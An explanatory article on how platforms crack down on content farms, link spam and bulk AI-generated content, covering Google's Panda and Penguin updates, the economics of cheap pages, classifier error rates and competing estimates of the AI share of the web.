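# Platform crackdowns on content farms and spam, and what they teach about governing AI-generated content

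## How platforms police content quality, and how to tell whether it worked

Search engines, social networks and streaming services mostly show material that other people made. They rank and recommend it, and often share advertising money with whoever posted it, which gives publishers a reason to keep producing whatever the ranking system currently favours. When a platform decides that too much of this material is junk, it sometimes changes its rules or ranking systems to act against a whole class of low-quality or manipulative content at once. Such a change is a quality crackdown. Google made a famous one in 2011, and search engines and social platforms have since targeted paid links, clickbait, copied posts and, more recently, text, video and music that people generate in bulk with AI.

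### Low quality, deception and AI authorship

A content farm is a business that publishes large amounts of cheap material chosen for the traffic and advertising it will draw. The best known around 2010 was Demand Media, which paid freelancers small sums for how-to articles on whatever people were searching for. Spam is defined more by its purpose than by its quality. Google uses the word for techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently, such as hiding keywords in white text on a white background or buying links from other sites. Mass-produced AI content, popularly called "AI slop", is material generated in bulk with AI and little human work.

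A page can be content-farm output, spam or AI-generated without being the other two, though public debate tends to conflate them. A content-farm article may be dull but accurate and written by a person. A plumber who has a language model write the boiler-repair pages on his site deceives nobody. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of websites whose text is mostly machine-made, found many sites roughly like his, belonging to contractors, clinics and other small businesses.

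There is little evidence so far on whether AI text is worse on average. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took 33 monthly samples of newly archived English pages between 2022 and 2025 and checked whether months with more AI text also had more factual errors. They found no significant link (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27), although three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed leaned towards believing there was one. With only 33 data points, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It did find that the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI pages than among the rest.

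Detecting AI authorship doesn't establish whether content breaks most platform rules, because most rules don't depend on who or what wrote it. Google's rule against scaled content abuse, for example, covers unoriginal bulk content "no matter how it's created". A platform that treated AI authorship as evidence of spam would penalise the plumber who used AI and miss content farms that use human writers.

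### The levers

Labels are the mildest measure. Michigan Public (2025) reported that TikTok and Instagram label some AI-generated posts. A label by itself changes neither reach nor income. Demotion leaves content online but ranks it lower in results or shows it to fewer people. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a form of demotion at Snapchat, which announced that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. It also describes a gentler step at Pinterest, where users can limit the AI content in their own feeds. Demonetisation also leaves content online but cuts off its advertising or royalty income, as YouTube does with repetitive videos.

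Removal takes down a single item or, in a search engine, drops it from the results. Termination closes an account or channel and removes what it published. An upload limit caps how much one account may submit in a given period, regardless of quality, so the platform does not have to judge the content.

Platforms apply most of these measures through classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as spam and not spam, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Google also uses manual actions, in which a human reviewer penalises a specific site. Google notifies the owner, who can fix the site and ask for reconsideration. When the ranking system demotes a site automatically, the owner gets no notice and has to guess from falling traffic whether the cause is a rule, a competitor or a change in what people search for.

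### When a page pays

Whether any of this changes what publishers do depends on money, and a very simple model goes a long way. Let a page earn *d* dollars a day, stay up for *T* days and cost *c* dollars to make. It pays if

*d* × *T* > *c*

Suppose a page earns two cents a day. An article that a content farm buys from a freelancer for $15 would need 750 days to recover its cost, while a page that a language model writes for one cent would need half a day. If the platform finds and removes both after 30 days, each will have earned 60 cents. The farm will have lost $14.40 on its article and will stop ordering them, but the AI publisher will have earned sixty times what it spent and will continue.

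To make the AI page unprofitable through removal alone, the platform would have to remove it within twelve hours. If the platform instead demoted the page and left it up for 30 days, it would have to cut the page's daily income by more than 98%. Even if the platform removed 80% of AI pages as soon as they appeared, and the other 20% lasted 30 days, the average page would still bring in 12 cents against a cost of one cent.

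Measures that act on more than a single page work better. Terminating an account removes all its pages at once, and the owner loses the time and reputation that went into building it, which AI has not made easy to replace. An upload limit caps total profit: at 59 cents a page, a limit of a hundred pages a month holds it to $59. Demonetisation sets *d* to zero, provided the platform controls the income.

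He and Govindan's data show how much volume matters. The largest cluster they found consists of 18 sites that all collect money through one account at AdSense, Google's advertising service for publishers. Each site covers a narrow keyword, such as eggs, and together they hold over 290,000 posts. At the illustrative rates above, that many posts would cost about $2,900 to write with AI and $4.35 million to commission from freelancers. Another group of 32 identical-looking sites carried no advertising. They linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to lift their search rankings, and a ban from advertising would not affect that income.

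The model leaves out, among other things, how uneven income is. A maker of AI cat videos told Michigan Public that he had an unusually good May because he added characters from a popular meme. A few hits like that can make up for many failures, and if a hit earns most of its money in the first days, late removal is even less effective than the average suggests.

### Reading a platform's error figures

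Suppose a video site has a million channels and 10,000 of them are spam. The base rate, the share of all items that break the rule, is 1%. The site's classifier has 80% recall, the share of rule-breaking items that it flags, so it catches 8,000 spam channels. It also wrongly flags 1% of the honest channels, or 9,900. Its precision, the share of flagged items that break the rule, is therefore 8,000 out of 17,900, or 45%. More than half of the penalties would fall on people who did nothing wrong, yet the platform could truthfully say that its classifier judges 98.8% of channels correctly.

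Raise the share of spam to 10% and leave the classifier alone:

| | 1% of channels are spam | 10% of channels are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam channels | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Right flags | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 45% | 90% |

A tool that does very well on a test set that is half spam can therefore do badly across a whole site. It will also get worse as a crackdown succeeds, because each spam channel the platform removes lowers the base rate for the next round.

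For websites, He and Govindan make the same calculation. If 5% of sites were mostly machine-written and a detector caught them all but also flagged 1% of human sites, about one in six of its flags would be wrong. In their tests, judging each site by 15 pages instead of one reduced wrong flags to 0.12% of human sites. At that rate, the imaginary video site would wrongly flag about 1,200 honest channels, and if 1% of channels were spam, its precision would rise from 45% to 87%.

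Outsiders seldom get to see precision. A platform may instead publish an overturn rate, the share of penalties that it later reverses, but this figure depends on whether the platform divides reversals by appeals or by all penalties. Suppose the site terminates all 17,900 flagged channels, 2,000 owners appeal and 600 of them win. The overturn rate is 30% of appeals, or 3.4% of all penalties. Both figures are below the true share of wrongful terminations, 55%, because many innocent owners never appeal and a reviewer who looks at the same evidence as the classifier is likely to repeat its mistakes.

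### How much new material is AI-made

Until recently, even the share of online content generated by AI was a guess. A 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) compared that forecast with a measured share of about half of new articles.

The best estimate for the web as a whole is that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The estimated share is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is close to 30% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu.

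A raw count of flags mixes true hits with false alarms, but anyone who knows a detector's error rates can recover the true share by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the million channels with 1% spam, (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) gives 1%. Visokay and colleagues do the equivalent with a statistical model that treats the error rates as uncertain and lets them differ between kinds of page. They estimated the false-alarm rates from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anybody published AI text and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of human English text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones.

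The recall figures are less reliable because they come from benchmark texts generated by models from 2025 or earlier, and the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text. The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters and most of social media.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and archive but flagged a much lower share, 10% of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for detector errors, but that explains little of the gap. If the detector catches about 72% of AI text, as it did on one of the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%. More of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded short pages, stripped menus and other boilerplate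 from the rest, and set the detector's threshold differently. Neither team reports how much each of these choices contributes to the threefold gap between these two careful estimates.

The AI share is higher among new pages, since much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after that release. Pew Research Center cautions in the methodology published with the essay that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and that these are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also found a share of about 35% among newly published websites by mid-2025. They judged each page by its longest paragraph and used a commercial detector's results without adjustment.

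The marketing firm Graphite gives the highest figure in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It estimates that half of new English articles are mainly AI-written, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. But it counted only dated pages with article markup, and it did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had reworked. Visokay and colleagues see growth of about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, which is compatible with Graphite's plateau because they measure everything online at a given moment. The AI share of that total can keep rising while the share among new articles stays the same.

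He and Govindan, who count whole sites, found that 20.9% of those first archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine text, down from 25.0% for the first half of 2025. The fall may well be an artefact of their free detector, which missed all 67 sites they built in September 2026 with the updated AI tool of the website company Wix, and every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. He and Govindan therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

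Video has no comparable sample. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened new accounts and sorted the first 500 videos by hand. It classed nearly 60% on TikTok as "AI slop" in May 2026, and 21% on YouTube's short-video feed. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that its sorting was subjective. Kapwing also concedes, in The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, that the test cannot separate the algorithm's choices from the volume of uploads. The percentages therefore describe what the apps showed new accounts, not the share of AI slop among all videos. For music, the usual figures are counts of AI tracks among daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer, which are a poor guide to what people hear.

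### What to ask of a crackdown

An evaluation of a crackdown should measure collateral damage, meaning harm to people or sites that were not the target. The best evidence would be a random sample of penalised accounts that outsiders re-examine against the rule. Failing that, overturn rates help if the platform reports both the number of appeals and the number of penalties. Traffic or income records from sites the rule was never meant for also help. Spammers complain as well as wrongly penalised owners, so complaints can show that some mistakes happened but not how often.

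Adversarial adaptation means the changes that targets make to keep their reach or income under the new rule. Evidence about it has to cover a year or more, and someone other than the platform has to count the rule-breaking content in the same way before and after the rule. Tracing owners from one site or account to the next also helps, as He and Govindan did with shared advertising IDs. A fall in the number of removals doesn't by itself show whether there is less spam or the classifier has stopped recognising it.

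Transparency, the last of the three questions, is easier to check because it concerns what the platform published: the text of the rule and the date it took effect, the number of penalties, the share reversed and the total used to calculate that share, the reasons it gave to each owner, and the data it let researchers use. Platforms should not have to disclose everything, because spammers could use a list of a spam classifier's signals to evade it. Counts and error rates are far less useful to spammers, and outsiders need them to check for mistakes and adaptation.

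## Google's Panda update against content farms, 2011

Demand Media, which started in 2006, used search data to choose its topics. Its software estimated what an article on a subject such as planting tomatoes would earn from advertising over several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. More than 7,000 writers produced 5,000 articles and videos a day, or about 1.8 million a year, for $10 to $20 each. A stock analyst quoted in Mangalindan's *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (2011) put the output at two million articles in a year.

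The pages ranked well partly because they had few rivals. Hardly any publisher would pay for an article on how to calculate age from a birth date, a title that Fortune (2010) singled out for ridicule, so a page that matched the search word for word could easily come first. Demand Media also worked hard at search engine optimisation, the craft of getting pages to rank well. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* points to two articles on eHow, the company's main site, titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards", one for each wording of the same search. According to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*, the company also owned a domain registrar and redirected expired web addresses to eHow, so that old links to those addresses now counted in eHow's favour. (Google's main campaign against link spam began only in 2012.)

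In its IPO filing, Demand Media estimated that about 40% of its page views came from search engines, mostly Google. Google's advertising services supplied 26% of its revenue in the first half of 2010. Google therefore controlled much of the company's traffic and a good part of its income, and it chose to target the traffic.

### From testers' answers to a score

Spam filters did little against articles that were grammatical and on topic. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithms, told Wired that a faster indexing system had brought in many good new pages and many poor ones. He said the problem had shifted from "random gibberish" to readable but shallow prose. Matt Cutts, the head of Google's webspam team, joined Singhal for the interview, which McGee reports on in *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*.

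Google first had testers from outside the company answer questions about the trustworthiness and quality of sites. Engineers then trained a classifier to reproduce their judgements from measurable features of the sites. Google could run the classifier on sites that no tester had seen, and the ranking system demoted those that scored badly. Inside Google, the project was called Panda, after the engineer Navneet Panda.

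Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011) lists 23 questions of the kind its engineers had in mind. They include whether readers would give the site their credit card details, whether an article has too many advertisements, and whether readers would expect to see it in a printed magazine. Another asks whether the content is "mass-produced by or outsourced to a large number of creators", which comes close to describing Demand Media. Google kept the actual ranking signals secret so that publishers could not game them.

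The classifier could not measure trust directly. It could only detect traits that tended to go with trust or the lack of it, and an honest site might share those traits with a content farm. Blind Five Year Old's *Farmer Update About Sites Not Content* (2011), a critique on a search-marketing blog, argued within days of the launch that the sites Google wanted to demote had no distinctive set of traits, so any adjustment that lowered them would lower others too.

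### Good pages on weak sites

Panda scored sites as a whole. Google confirmed in May that poor content on some parts of a site could lower the whole site's rankings, and advised owners to improve, merge, or remove weak pages, or move them to another domain.

Google did not publish the formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose that a page's place in the results depends on

*r* × *q*

where *r* is how well the page answers the search and *q*, between 0 and 1, is the quality score of its site. An excellent page with *r* = 90 on a site with *q* = 0.7 scores 63. It loses to a middling page with *r* = 70 on a site with *q* = 1.

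There are good reasons to accept that loss. A whole site gives a classifier much more evidence than one short article does, which is also why He and Govindan got fewer false alarms from 15 pages than from one. A site score also lowers the ranking of all a content farm's pages at once, including future ones, so the farm can't make up for the demotion simply by publishing more. Google used site-wide scoring again in its 2022 helpful content system.

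A site-wide score mainly hurts sites where many people publish independently, because a careful author there shares a score with thousands of strangers. Blind Five Year Old gives an example from Education.com. Before Panda, the site's information centre on bullying came first in a search for "school bullying". Afterwards, Wikipedia came first, followed by an ABC News piece that included links to stories about the actor Charlie Sheen. It is debatable whether the new results were better for parents, and one search proves little, but the site score could have pushed the bullying page down regardless of its quality.

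### February and April

Google announced the change on 24 February 2011 in *Finding more high-quality sites in search*. It applied only in the United States, where it noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. Within days, search-analytics firms were publishing lists of the sites that had lost prominence. One firm, Sistrix, compiles a visibility index, which estimates a site's prominence from its rankings for a sample of keywords. According to Sistrix figures reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers*, Suite101, a site of freelance articles, had lost 94% of its visibility, Yahoo's Associated Content 93% and HubPages, where anyone could publish articles, 87%.

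eHow went up, from 270 to 310 on the same index. Part of the gain was probably mechanical, since somebody had to take the places that its competitors lost. Why eHow's own score held up is less clear. SEO Book credits its better design, some older articles of decent quality and its wide media exposure, but that is a guess from outside.

eHow escaped the first version of Panda but fell in the second, less than seven weeks later. On 11 April Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on which sites users had blocked from their results, in some "high-confidence situations" (Singhal, 2011). The new version also covered more of the "long tail", rarely visited sites that the first version had been unable to assess. These additions affected about 2% of US queries. Search Engine Land's *Panda Update* reported that Sistrix put eHow's loss of visibility at 66%.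 It speculated that Google's engineers had adjusted the system after eHow's escape surprised them, though Singhal's post does not mention eHow.

In August 2011, Google extended the Panda update to more languages, noticeably affecting 6% to 9% of queries in most of them (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

### Why the estimates of the damage differ

In a statement of 18 April, reprinted in TheDomains' *Demand Media Issues Statement On Google's Panda & It's Effect on eHow* (2011), Demand Media accused unnamed third parties of having "significantly overstated" the fall in eHow's traffic. It conceded only "moderately lower" growth in page views. More figures followed over the year. McGee's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%* reported estimates from Hitwise, which tracked where people went after leaving Google. The Los Angeles Times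 cited visitor counts from the audience-measurement firm comScore, and Mangalindan gave the losses that Demand Media later reported.

| Source of figure | What fell | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix | eHow's visibility index, April | 66% |
| Hitwise | Demand Media's share of visits leaving Google, January to April | 40% |
| Hitwise | eHow's share of those visits | 29% |
| comScore | Demand Media's visitors, January to July | 25% |
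| Demand Media | Referrals from search engines | 20% |
| Demand Media | eHow's page views | 12% |

These numbers can differ this much even if everyone reported them honestly. Sistrix checked about a million keywords and weighted each ranking by the clicks that a result in that position usually gets, but it did not observe any visits. Demand Media had written millions of pages, many for searches too rare to be in the sample. If eHow held up better on those searches, the Sistrix index would exaggerate its loss. Hitwise did try to measure visits, but it reported a share of Google's outgoing traffic, which fell from 0.57% to 0.34%. A share can fall because Google sends more visitors to other sites, even if the number of visits stays the same.

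Total page views change less than search visits, because many readers do not come from a search engine. If Demand Media had lost 66% of its search visits when search supplied 40% of its page views, its total page views would have dropped by only 26%. The company's preferred measure, growth in total page views, also made its performance look better because it included views of new articles. A company that adds thousands of articles a day can report growth while its average article loses readers.

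A few sites reported figures that differed from Sistrix's, in both directions. Sistrix's data implied that GreatSchools, an information site for parents, lost about 56% of its Google traffic in April. The site's consultant said in SEO Book's *Interview of Jonah Stein* that the true figure was 30%, and that total page views were down 13%. Sistrix's February list showed the technology site Ubergizmo losing 73% of its ranking positions, but its owner posted data from Google's webmaster tool that showed more search traffic than before. Sistrix estimated that DaniWeb, a forum for IT professionals, lost 61% of its positions, while its founder, Dani Horowitz, commented under Blind Five Year Old's critique that 70% of its US traffic had disappeared overnight.

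So the index was too high in one case, wrong about the direction in another and, if anything, too low in the last. Domain Name Wire concluded at the time that the published estimates were at best "directionally accurate". That seems fair for large sites that several firms agreed on, but it may overstate how accurate the estimates were for small sites.

### Sites that Google was not after

DaniWeb was not a content farm, and neither was Digital Inspiration, Amit Agarwal's technology blog. Sistrix estimated that Digital Inspiration lost 85% of its ranking positions. Sistrix's list also included SpringerLink, an academic publisher's platform, down 49%, and cnx.org, a library of free teaching materials, down 80%. Given the index's record with Ubergizmo, a place on the list doesn't prove that a site lost readers, but Agarwal saw the drop in his own traffic data.

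One site owner assumed that Google had penalised him in error and filed a reconsideration request. He later realised this was unlikely to work, as he explains in Digital Inspiration's *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks After Google's Panda Update*. Such requests apply only to manual actions, and Google had taken none against his site. Its traffic had fallen because a formula applied to every site gave it a low score. To help him, Google would have had to change the formula or make an exception, and Google's Amit Singhal ruled out manual exceptions in April. Site owners could post in a help forum, and Google would "consider this feedback" for later versions.

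Agarwal therefore cleaned up his site without knowing what was wrong with it. He hid most of his tag and category pages from Google, deleted useless tags and repaired broken links, but left his advertisements where they were. Traffic picked up after 10 March, two weeks after the fall, and he could not tell whether he had fixed the problem or Google had adjusted the algorithm. Deon Designs' *Google Panda Two Years Later* (2013), a repost of a Search Engine Land article, shows a similar puzzle at Motor Trend, a car magazine that would seem to pass the printed-magazine test by definition. Its site lost visibility in February 2011, regained it in July, then dropped and recovered again within weeks. By 2013 its visibility was higher than before Panda.

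Nobody outside Google knows how many such sites there were, and the owners' complaints cannot settle it.

### HubPages splits itself up

HubPages tried a different remedy by giving each author a subdomain (a separate address under the main one). In notes that SiliconANGLE (2011) published in August, the company said it had spent five months trying to work out what Panda measured, and that only this change seemed to help. Google can treat a subdomain as a separate site, so the move kept weak authors from lowering the others' rankings, though it didn't change the articles.

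The idea of using subdomains came at least partly from Google. SEO Book's *Google Says "Let a TRILLION Subdomains Bloom"* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Cutts had suggested them to HubPages' chief executive, Paul Edmondson, in June. SEO Book complained that Google had denied giving personal advice on Panda and then gave it to a company that had publicly criticised Google. However, Google's general advice, given to Search Engine Roundtable, was that site owners should not expect a boost from simply adding a subdomain.

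Search Engine Roundtable also doubted that HubPages had escaped Panda. Google updated Panda by hand from time to time, and the last known update was around 16 June. HubPages began its test only in late June, so new scores could hardly explain an improvement in the first weeks. A new subdomain may have had no score yet, which would fit Stein's experience. He moved one section of a client's site to a subdomain, and its traffic recovered almost at once. It fell by 20% at the next update but stayed well above its earlier low. The client's blog, which he also moved, did not improve until a later update, when the whole site recovered. He later concluded that bad content keeps its Panda score when it is moved.

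HubPages did better than a temporary gap in the scores would predict, at least for a while. Search Engine Land listed it among the winners from a later version, Panda 2.5. But by February 2013, most of the gain had disappeared. Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Two Years Later* puts its visibility at 62% below the pre-Panda level, based on an index from Searchmetrics, a rival of Sistrix. Edmondson was still looking for a lasting solution. He now runs the Arena Group. The Next Web's *The Arena Group is renaming itself Paradium.AI, and its revenue just halved* reports that the company launched a platform for AI-made videos and articles in August 2026.

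### The end of the cheap article

Demand Media removed thousands of redundant articles, required eHow's writers to know their subject and halved its spending on cheap how-to pieces. Freelancers told Mangalindan that the number of available assignments had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500 or fewer. With 40% less traffic, the $15 article from the earlier example would need 1,250 days instead of 750 to earn back its cost, and Google might change the ranking again before then.

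The company's revenue held up, partly because it also sold domain names, which brought in 37% of revenue in the first half of 2010. AP's *Demand Media 1Q results ease worries about Google* (2011) reported 48% growth for the first quarter, which ended before eHow's fall. Revenue in the last quarter of 2011 was still higher than a year earlier, at $84.4 million, but a $1 million profit had become a $6.4 million loss. The share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October. Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* cites comScore figures showing that eHow's US visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013.

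Other content farms did worse. Searchmetrics checked 22 of the original losers in February 2013, and none had regained its pre-Panda visibility. Yahoo, which had paid an estimated $100 million for Associated Content in 2010, dropped the name and deleted more than 75,000 articles. Mahalo, another how-to site, laid off staff within a week of the launch and eventually stopped relying on search advertising for its income. Suite101 decided to stop publishing articles. A list of the biggest losers makes a crackdown look more lasting than it was, because it leaves out sites that fell less and recovered. Still, Panda very probably had a lot to do with so many owners abandoning the same business within two years.

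### Google's defence and the missing studies

Google relied on its own tests to defend Panda. Singhal described the algorithm as "very accurate at detecting site quality", and in August Google cited "scientific evaluation data" that showed better results across the board, along with a very positive response from users. It gave no error rate with either claim. Both claims could be true even if Panda was ruining some good sites, because the average search can improve despite serious mistakes about individual sites.

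Google also offered one check that did not rely on its own testers. The week before the launch, it had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their search results. Google reported that Panda addressed 84% of the "several dozen or so" sites that these users blocked most, and called this "strong independent confirmation". The figure is a kind of recall and does not measure precision, so a classifier that demoted half the web might have scored just as well. The users were also few and unusual, since they had installed a new extension within days of its release. In April, Google began using blocking data in its rankings, after which agreement with that data was no longer independent evidence.

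Academic studies of Panda's effects appear to be scarce. Nearly all the evidence comes from Google, from companies that lost traffic or from firms that sell search data and advice. The launch would have suited a proper study because Panda applied for more than six weeks to searches in the United States but not to English-language searches elsewhere. During that period, Dan Abbamont compared results for some 60,000 queries on Google's American and Canadian sites. His work appears in Search Engine Land's round-up of the sites that lost out in February. HubPages ranked 31 places lower on average in the American results, and the article directory EzineArticles ranked 34 places lower. Search Engine Land objected that Google tailors results to each country, so some of the difference may have existed before Panda. The same comparison from a week before the launch would have shown how much of it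 did. Someone would also have had to show people both sets of results, without telling them which was which, to find out whether searchers got better answers.

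## Google's campaign against link spam, 2012–2016

After Panda, which rated sites on their own pages, Google's next big quality crackdown came in April 2012 and targeted links from other sites. People had been buying and faking these links for years to get higher rankings.

### Links as votes

PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, counts a link from one page to another as a vote. A vote weighs more if it comes from a page that has many votes itself, and less if that page links to many others. In simplified form, the score of a page *p* is

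score(*p*) = *s* + 0.85 × the sum of score(*q*) ÷ links(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*

Here *s* is a small amount that every page gets, and links(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. A page with a score of 6 and three links passes on 1.7 through each of them. If it had 100 links, it would pass on only about 0.05 through each. Because every score depends on others, the computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

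The votes are informative as long as people link to pages because they find them useful. But since every page receives *s*, somebody can give a shop a thousand small votes by creating a thousand empty pages that all link to it. Links are also easy to sell, because adding one takes the owner of a page almost no effort and the site that receives it may gain customers. By 2012, PageRank was only one of more than 200 ranking signals, but Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) acknowledged that its fame made it a target for spammers.

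Before the crackdown, a small business could climb to the top of the first page with links from directories and article sites that existed only to provide them. Search Engine Watch's *The Current Status of Google's Penguin Algorithm* (2015), by a consultant who audits links, describes many owners who had hired someone to promote their site and didn't know that the work broke Google's rules. Links were also cheap. *Infographic: Testing Negative SEO* (2012) reports that TastyPlacement, a marketing firm in Texas, paid $5 for 7,000 links from forum profiles and $15 for 45,000 from blog comments, though moderators let few of the comments through. Some spammers got links from honest sites without paying. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes the honey pot, a set of useful pages on a subject such as films or programming that attracts links from other sites and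 uses hidden links to pass the ranking credit to a spam page.

### The Penguin update

In April 2012, Google (2012) announced an algorithm change, soon known as Penguin, that would lower the rankings of sites it believed were violating its existing guidelines. Matt Cutts, who wrote the post, named keyword stuffing and link schemes as typical violations and gave the example of a page of garbled text with unrelated links. He wrote that most of the affected sites were less blatant, and that people might not recognise them as spam without "deep analysis or expertise". He kept the signals it used secret, as Google had done with Panda. By October, Search Engine Land had concluded that the change mainly hit sites with too many low-quality incoming links (*Google Penguin Update 3 Released*, 2012).

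Penguin changed the results for about 3.1% of English queries enough that a regular user might notice, compared with about 12% for the first Panda update. In Polish, where there was more spam, the figure was 5%. Cutts later explained that replacing the tenth result might not count as noticeable, while a change in the top five was more likely to. These percentages don't measure how many sites lost traffic, or how many of those sites had bought links.

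### Repaired sites that stayed demoted

On 16 October 2012, six months after Penguin's launch, Google released the disavow tool. A site's owner uploads a text file listing pages or whole domains, and Google then disregards their links to the site. Google told owners to get bad links taken down first and use the tool for the rest. It intended the tool mainly for people notified of a manual action over "unnatural links", and said others generally did not need to worry about it. But owners hit by Penguin got no notice and had to guess which links to disavow.

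Commenting on Google's post, one reader predicted that anxious consultants would cripple good sites by disavowing harmless links. Another expected spammers to buy links freely and disavow the worst of them later. Removing links could also be profitable. TastyPlacement paid the owner of some spam blogs to remove links to a client's site, and he later charged a similar fee for adding new ones.

Even a thorough clean-up had no effect until Google ran Penguin again, which it did at irregular intervals, sometimes with new criteria and sometimes only with fresh data. The figures below are Google's. Most are from Search Engine Land's *Google Releases Penguin 3.0* (2014), the 2.3% is from Cutts's *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (2013), and the figure for October 2014 is from Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin 3.0* (2014).

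| Release | Queries noticeably affected | Months since the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2012 | 3.1% | – |
| 26 May 2012 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 October 2012 | 0.3% | 4 |
| 22 May 2013 | 2.3% | 7½ |
| 4 October 2013 | about 1% | 4½ |
| 17 October 2014 | under 1% | 12 |
| 23 September 2016 | no figure | 23 |

How long a site stayed demoted therefore depended heavily on when its owner finished the clean-up. Suppose two shops had bought the same links and were each losing $2,000 a month. One that finished at the start of July 2014 could hope to recover in October, after losing another $7,000. One that finished at the start of 2015 would have lost another $40,000 or more before the next run. The long wait was hardest on the owners who were most likely to comply, because a family firm could not give up the name its customers knew, whereas someone who had bought links deliberately could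 abandon the site and start another for a few dollars.

Recovery wasn't certain even then. Google's Pierre Far said that the 2014 release would help sites that had already cleaned up, and some did improve. Search Engine Watch describes others that had not recovered after more than two years of disavowing links. These cases came mostly from people who needed help, so they cannot show how common the problem was. Haynes, who also draws on consulting cases, describes an online shop that Penguin hit severely in April 2012. Its rankings improved more than four years later, after the September 2016 release.

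Gary Illyes of Google's ranking team explained the delay by saying that Google could have kept running the old Penguin but would have hurt more and more site owners, according to Search Engine Roundtable. That comes close to admitting that the old version did too much damage to use again. Google nevertheless left the existing demotions in place while it worked on a replacement.

### Ignoring bad links

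Google released the new version of Penguin on 23 September 2016. Illyes (2016) explained in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* that Google would now reassess pages whenever it revisited them, so owners would usually see the effect of repairs soon afterwards. Penguin would also devalue spam "rather than affecting ranking of the whole site", so a bad link would mostly stop counting. Google told Search Engine Land (2016) that Penguin worked at a "finer granularity than sites" but not only on single pages.

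This was fairer to owners, but it made Penguin harder to study. Google did not say what share of queries was affected, and it stopped announcing refreshes, so outsiders no longer had dates for comparing rankings before and after.

The disavow tool still exists, but Practical Ecommerce's *Do We Still Need Google Disavow?* reports that link penalties have become rare and recommends the tool only to sites with a manual action over links. Bing has removed its version. Google's John Mueller expects Google to do the same eventually, according to Search Engine Land's *Google disavow link tool will go away at some point*.

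### Could a rival sink a site?

If bad links could lower a site's ranking, a competitor could sabotage the site by buying such links to it, which search marketers call negative SEO. Google once said on its help page that there was "almost nothing" a competitor could do to harm a site's ranking. It later changed the page to say only that it "works hard to prevent" such harm. Schwartz (2012), in *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO*, dates the new wording to around 14 March 2012, before Penguin, so the change is not evidence that Penguin made sabotage easier.

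TastyPlacement tested the idea on a site it owned, which ranked third for "pool cleaning Houston". After the firm bought the comment and forum links, the site rose to second place. The firm then paid $20 for links in the sidebars of four spam blogs, and by the next day the site had dropped off the first page. A few days after the firm published its results, the site had recovered to 16th. The timing suggests that the sidebar links caused the drop, but the firm tested only one rather thin site, with no similar site for comparison, within weeks of Penguin's launch, when many rankings were changing anyway.

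An attack on a stronger site appeared to fail. Rand Fishkin, the head of the marketing-software company SEOmoz, publicly invited spammers to try to damage his site's rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Negative SEO Beat SEOmoz?* (2012) reports that the site received a warning about unnatural links but that its rankings did not appear to suffer. Fishkin later pointed out that Google might have protected the site by hand because the challenge had been in the news. In SparkToro's *If Negative SEO is Possible, We Need an Irrefutable, Public Example*, he mentions a trade poll in which 48% of respondents said they had personally knocked a competitor out of the rankings. He believed that sabotage was possible but knew of no public case that proved it.

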